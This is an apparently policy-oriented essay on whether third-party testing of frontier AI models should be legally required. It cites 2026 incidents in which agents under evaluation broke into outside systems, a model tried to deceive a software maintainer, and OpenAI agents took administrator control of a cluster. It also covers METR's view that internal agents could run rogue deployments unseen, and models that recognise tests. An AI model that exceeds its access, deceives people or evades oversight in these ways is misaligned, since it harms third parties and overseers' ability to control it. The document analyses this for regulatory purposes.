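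A developer can also ignore what outsiders find. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* covers 449 evaluation reports published between March 2023 and August 2026. Of 179 findings that indicated a significant risk, 154 (86%) had no specific and proportionate public response from the company, such as a new safeguard. The researchers counted a response only if the company publicly linked it to the finding, so the 154 may include problems that companies fixed without saying so. Outsiders usually can't tell whether a company acted on a warning. More testing would not change this unless the law also required developers to answer each serious finding.

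Companies can also narrow or end outside scrutiny that they allow voluntarily. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) notes that the investigators of the Hugging Face attack could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. Defenders of voluntary access can cite its results. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which they would run without human knowledge.

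These impressive results suggest that compulsory testing should not replace testing by invitation where that already works. They also show how much would stay hidden if a company stopped inviting anyone. A law could set a minimum, but a legal right to information does not guarantee access to it. Kalkar and colleagues describe how Michigan's state auditor asked the unemployment agency for data about an automated system, and the agency failed to provide credible, complete answers on time because it depended on an outside software company for the data. An AI law would have the same problem if it bound developers but not contractors such as Irregular, which built and ran tests for four developers.

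Developers' test results are also hard to compare. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* finds that only two of the SWE-bench Verified scores Anthropic published with Claude Opus 4.6, both for older Claude models, were comparable with each other. On a mathematics competition, OpenAI chose each answer by a vote across 64 attempts for its o1 model but 8 for o3. Common tests would fix this, but they become outdated quickly, and any error in them affects every developer's results. A statute that named SWE-bench Verified or its successor, both of which OpenAI abandoned in 2026, would have been out of date within months. A better law would require common rules for reporting how a test was run and leave the choice of tasks to a body that can change them.

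Comparable tests could help developers too. In 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access to its Fable 5 model days after launch. Anthropic disputed that the technique behind the order was dangerous and said rival models could do the same. Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* criticizes the lack of a neutral way to settle the dispute. A shared test could have shown whether rival models had the same ability, though how much risk to accept would have remained a political question.

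The strongest argument for compulsory testing after 2026 is that failed evaluations can affect people outside the industry. Hugging Face's users had no say in OpenAI's hacking test, and neither did the software maintainer whom Claude Mythos 5 tried to deceive. Kalkar and colleagues trace recent calls for stronger oversight to breaches like these. Victims can sue only if they know they have been attacked, and the first two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had noticed nothing. This weakens the argument, which supporters of lighter regulation might make, that the threat of damages should make developers careful.

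### Aviation, medicines and financial audit

Campaigners for compulsory testing nearly always compare AI with older industries. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) says that makers of cars, toys, aircraft and drugs cannot simply vouch for their own products, and that accredited outsiders audit public companies. It also says that AI safety claims rest "entirely" on evaluations by the companies themselves or by vendors they select, but this overlooks government testers such as Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). The comparisons are still useful, but each supports a slightly different rule.

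Aviation has compulsory certification and an excellent safety record, but the US Federal Aviation Administration delegated much of the certification work on the 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Compulsory testing can therefore turn back into self-assessment if the regulator lacks the staff to do it, and AI regulators have far fewer experts than aviation regulators do. Aircraft are also easier to certify than AI models in one respect, because their designs change slowly after approval, while a developer can give a model new tools in an afternoon.

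Medicines are a weaker precedent for independent testing than people often assume, because drug companies normally run and pay for their own trials. The regulator decides what a trial must show, reviews the data, and can inspect the sites and refuse approval. This arrangement supports rules about method and access to raw results more than it supports requiring outside testers. A drug can't recognise that it is in a trial and behave differently, so a good result is stronger evidence for a drug than for a model.

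The rules for starting a drug trial fit the failures of 2026 better than the rules for approving a drug. An ethics committee has to approve a trial before anyone takes part, because the trial itself can hurt people. Hacking tests can also hurt people, but in 2026 nobody outside the testing organisations had to approve them.

Financial audit is the closest match to independent model testing, since an auditor checks a company's claims about itself. It is also where compulsory checking has failed most publicly. Arthur Andersen approved the accounts of the energy company Enron before Enron collapsed in 2001. The audit firm had earned about $52 million from Enron in 2000, more than half of it for work other than auditing. Congress then restricted the other services that auditors could sell to the companies they audit and created a board to oversee auditors. In 2020 the German payments company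 Wirecard admitted that €1.9 billion on its books probably did not exist, after the accounting firm EY had approved its accounts for years.

*The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime* draws the obvious lesson that developers should not choose their own assessors, even under conflict-of-interest rules. The history of compulsory audit shows that an auditor can overlook missing money, which is much better defined than a dangerous tendency in a model. It doesn't show that compulsory audit is useless, because nobody can count the frauds it deterred.

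Some industries are subject to more than a yearly audit. Charnock and colleagues list US laws that provide for on-site inspection in nuclear power, banking and meat production. The rules these inspectors apply cover both the plant or bank and what it produces. For AI, this would mean inspecting the sandbox and the monitors as well as the finished model.

### Objections to a mandate

The most reasonable objection to compulsory testing is that the science isn't ready. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to construct evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want, and the audits of broken benchmarks support this. In 2024, Anthropic expected third-party testing to become a legal requirement eventually, but thought that people would have to build prototypes before anyone knew what the standards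 should be.

In response to the worry that the science of evaluation is immature, Manheim argues in *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid* that trusting evaluations and ignoring them are both obvious mistakes. Developers are in an awkward position to raise this worry, because they already base decisions on evaluations. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* notes that the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all tie decisions about release and safeguards to thresholds informed by evaluations. Tests good enough for that purpose are good enough for an outsider to check, though they may not be good enough for a law that makes release depend on a particular score.

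A passed test may also reassure people more than it should. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that an evaluation gives only a lower bound on a model's abilities. A model that answers 60% of a set of security questions will probably do about as well on similar questions, but it may achieve much more in a real setting with approaches the testers never tried. In tests of behaviour, a pass is even weaker evidence if the model can tell it is being tested.

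This objection is right about what a pass means, and a law can account for it. Kalkar and colleagues want each finding to apply only to the version and uses the evaluator examined. They would also let an evaluator report that the evidence was insufficient, so that a company could not pass by withholding information. A bad result is more informative than a good one because it shows something the model did. It would therefore make sense for the law to add duties after a bad result but not remove any after a good one.

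Few people can do independent testing. Metreweli contrasted worldwide spending on AI of more than £2 trillion a year with AISI's £80 million, a ratio of about 25,000 to one. The comparison is a little unfair, since one country's institute could not be expected to match global investment, but it does show a real gap. A sudden mandate would force developers to compete for scarce evaluators or accept poor ones.

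The existing evaluators are also close to the companies. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* describes many as small and at risk of depending financially on the developers they assess. Kalkar and colleagues quote researchers at the Center for Democracy and Technology, who see "cultural or social entanglement" between evaluators and company staff and fear an intellectual "monoculture". In a discussion of *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, one commenter counters that expertise is rare, that financial regulation has the same revolving door, and that critics should point to particular bad decisions instead of friendships. That standard is fair to individuals, but it doesn't help with a blind spot the whole group shares, because nobody in the group will point it out.

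A mandate might reduce both problems over time. According to a commentary in Fortune (2026), the FRONTIER Act would turn independent verification into a field of its own, with engineers, auditors and eventually insurers. Evaluators with a legal right of access would also risk less by reporting unfavourable results. In the first few years, however, there would be too few evaluators to meet demand.

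### What METR's security incidents suggest

Every outsider with access to an unreleased model gives thieves another way to steal it. METR, which has some of the most sensitive access of any evaluator, had two security incidents in 2026, which it disclosed and calls near-misses (METR, 2026).

In March, a METR researcher ran AI agents on a personal cloud server that held a key to METR's account for public models. The server was supposed to require a login, but a flaw in an AI-written app silently turned the login off. Attackers stole the key and used it for three weeks, consuming credits worth about $600,000. METR had received the credits for free and had no spending limit on the key. Heavy usage and strange error messages were so common at METR that the theft didn't stand out. The researcher had no access to sensitive models, so the attackers got only the access that any paying customer could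 get.

The May incident came closer to a serious breach. Attackers spent some time probing METR's public systems, apparently seeking access to frontier models for financial gain. METR had also accidentally exposed a faulty query service that could have given an intruder access to unpublished evaluation data. The database was meant to hold only results from public models, but it also contained some output from more sensitive ones. An independent security researcher found and reported the fault. The attackers had interacted with the same service in passing, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the fault or read private data.

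METR has since hired a security lead and separated its public applications from its internal systems. The incidents are still good evidence for the objection, because METR had invested in security and avoided a leak partly by luck. A mandate would bring in newer and smaller evaluators, some of them probably less careful. Charnock and colleagues answer that evaluators can work inside the developer's offices, under its physical controls, and take little information away. This would have kept sensitive results out of METR's database, but it also lets the developer watch its evaluators. Developers are hardly a safe alternative, since OpenAI's own agents gained administrator control of one of its research clusters in July.

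### Cost, foreign rivals and candour

Compliance costs weigh more on small companies than on large ones, so a mandate could leave the market to the developers it was meant to restrain. The recent laws address this by exempting most small developers from their heavier duties. Illinois, for example, requires audits only of developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Delay is a more serious concern if a company must wait for approval before each release. A yearly audit or an inspection of test environments need not hold up a release.

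Reynolds argues that a British law could do little to constrain frontier development, most of which takes place in the United States and China, and might leave Britain without technology it needs. This is a serious concern for a country of Britain's size, but a much weaker argument for the US Congress, whose laws would bind most frontier developers.

American critics of regulation worry that compulsory testing would burden American companies while their Chinese rivals did nothing. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies and found published safety results for only 31, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Nine had results at or before launch. But Carr (2026), in *US tech leaders are urgently calling for rules on AI*, points out that China already has an extensive system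 of assessment, filing and government oversight. A company can test privately or show its results to a regulator without publishing them, so Chinese developers may be less open than American ones and still have more legal duties.

Compulsory testing could also make companies less frank. METR worried that a harsh report on OpenAI would discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that companies may fear legal trouble if evaluators uncover improprieties. If the law requires testing, a company may send lawyers to every interview and write less down. A developer that now volunteers its transcripts might hand over only what the statute lists.

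Companies' record of voluntary candour is mixed, though. When Anthropic announced its first three incidents, it encouraged other labs to do similar reviews, but Google waited about seven weeks to confirm its own case. Under the present system, a company that publishes gets bad headlines that it might have avoided by waiting. A duty that applied to everyone would remove this disadvantage. Legislators could keep some of the benefits of trust by protecting employees who speak openly to evaluators and by punishing concealment more heavily than the original mistake.

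### Rules that protect companies more than people

The Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington advocacy group, doesn't oppose outside assessment, but its *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly built system could miss the most important risks, neglect the harms that affect people most, or "do more to protect AI companies than people". Its example is a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools. The law's scope appears to have been too narrow to meaningfully change what employers do.

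A shallow assessment of a frontier model can leave an injured person worse off than no assessment, because a favourable result may help the company in court. According to Kalkar and colleagues, Connecticut's pilot programme, enacted in May 2026, allows companies that pass an assessment to use it as supporting evidence in civil cases. An early draft of California's SB 813 would have given certified developers even stronger protection.

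The law may also define danger so narrowly that it excludes ordinary harm. Kalkar and colleagues describe a draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress. Under it, the government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft sets the threshold at 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, much like California's law, so it too would not have covered the known break-ins of 2026.

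These are faults in drafting, as supporters of a mandate could point out, but the warning still matters because companies help draft the bills and usually have more lawyers than the people who might be harmed. A simple check on any bill is to ask what a developer gains from passing the assessment. If passing protects the developer from lawsuits, the assessment needs to be very thorough to be worth having.

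### Would a mandate have prevented the failures of 2026?

The incidents of 2026 are weak evidence that AI companies need independent testers, although people often cite them as proof. OpenAI ran the test that led to the attack on Hugging Face, but Irregular, an outside company, built the environments from which four developers' models reached real systems. AISI, a public body, ran the British test. Anthropic describes the fault in its cases as lying "inside a third-party evaluation environment".

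Irregular was a contractor and never independent, but independence would not have closed the connection. AISI didn't depend on developers for its pay, and it still gave agents open internet access with nobody watching live.

Tests for dangerous skills are themselves risky, so a mandate for more testing could even have made things worse if it didn't also improve containment. Among the runs that Anthropic first reviewed, about one in 23,500 led to a break-in. At that rate, another 100,000 runs in equally faulty environments would cause about four more break-ins on average.

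The table separates a simple duty to have outsiders test models from three other duties that people often group with it. The entries are judgements about what would probably have happened.

| Failure | Outside testing of the model | Common containment standards | Inspection of the environment | Compulsory disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's test and the attack on Hugging Face | No effect on OpenAI's own sandbox | Might have removed the shared route to the internet | Might have stopped the restart on 7 July | Could have brought in outsiders after the warnings of June and July |
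| Irregular's tests for four developers | Already outside tests | Very likely to have prevented them, through a connection check before each run | Likely to have found the open connection | Faster warnings once a developer knew; nothing before that |
| AISI's test | Already an outside test | Likely to have blocked contact with strangers | Likely to have found the wrong prompts and the lack of live monitoring | Little, since AISI published within a week |
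| Broken public benchmarks | Could repeat the same errors | None | Likely to have found many of them | Would help if maintainers had to publish known faults |

Inspection and containment standards, rather than model tests, would provide most of the protection against failures of evaluation environments. They would have to cover government institutes and contractors as well as developers. Agents in the Hugging Face case used previously unknown software flaws, so even a sandbox that met every standard might have failed.

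An initial scan of METR's own evaluations found no evidence that agents had hacked third parties, although METR had not finished looking when it reported this. This is slight evidence that a competent outside evaluator may be able to avoid these accidents, but we can infer little from it about what new evaluators would do under a mandate.

Compulsory review might have helped indirectly. If Anthropic had faced a review like METR's every year, its staff might have found the January incident sooner. This would have shortened the delay for the organisation that the model attacked, but it would not have prevented the attack.

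Conflicts of interest, unequal access and results that nobody can compare are good reasons to make independent testing compulsory. The case has to rest on these reasons because the incidents are better evidence for compulsory safety rules that apply to anyone who tests a model.

### Duties short of compulsory testing

The lightest option is to require developers to report incidents without requiring them to give outside testers access, as California and New York do. Reporting needs few evaluators and causes little delay. It misses incidents that nobody notices and, where the legal definition requires an injury, those that injure no one. Protecting outside researchers would strengthen it. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found no major developer that fully protected good-faith outside researchers, and proposed a legal safe harbour. Neither this nor Longpre's similar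 proposal would extend to private test environments.

Another option is to require outside testing only above some level of danger. Kalkar and colleagues would base the requirement on use as well as on the model, since the same model might draft emails or screen job applicants, and perhaps only the screening warrants an outside evaluation. For frontier models, legislators usually rely on computing power or revenue, which are crude measures of danger but easy to check. Measured ability may be a better guide to danger, but the developer's own test would then decide whether an outsider needs to look, and a broken task can make a dangerous model look harmless. Outsiders would therefore need the right to spot-check models that fall just below the threshold.

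Dean Ball, an AI policy writer who worked on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, would stop regulating individual models. According to SmarterX's *The Government Says Its AI Testing Is Voluntary*, Ball argues that the government's voluntary testing programme has become an approval regime in which nobody knows what a developer must do to get a model cleared. He would have government-certified auditors check each company against its own published safety framework. This would avoid writing immature tests into law and would cover internal models that are never released. But a company could write an undemanding framework, so the government would have to set a minimum standard.

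Introducing duties in phases would combine parts of these positions. Dario Amodei's proposal, as Carr summarises it, starts with evaluators inside companies, then moves to regulation, coordination among democracies and finally global agreements that include China. The order seems reasonable, but it puts evaluators in place before making the tests themselves safe. The evidence from 2026 supports starting with containment standards, incident reports and inspections for anyone who tests dangerous abilities, because these address harm that has already happened and mostly require ordinary security skills. Annual audits could follow as the number of qualified auditors grows. Conditions on release could wait until evaluators can show that their tests predict how models behave outside testing, which may take a long time.

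One risk of phasing in compulsory testing is that the later stages never arrive. Illinois's law requires audits from 2028 unless someone repeals or overrides the requirement. A promise to consider compulsory testing once the science has matured has no deadline, and the companies with the most to lose from such testing would have a large say in when that point is reached.
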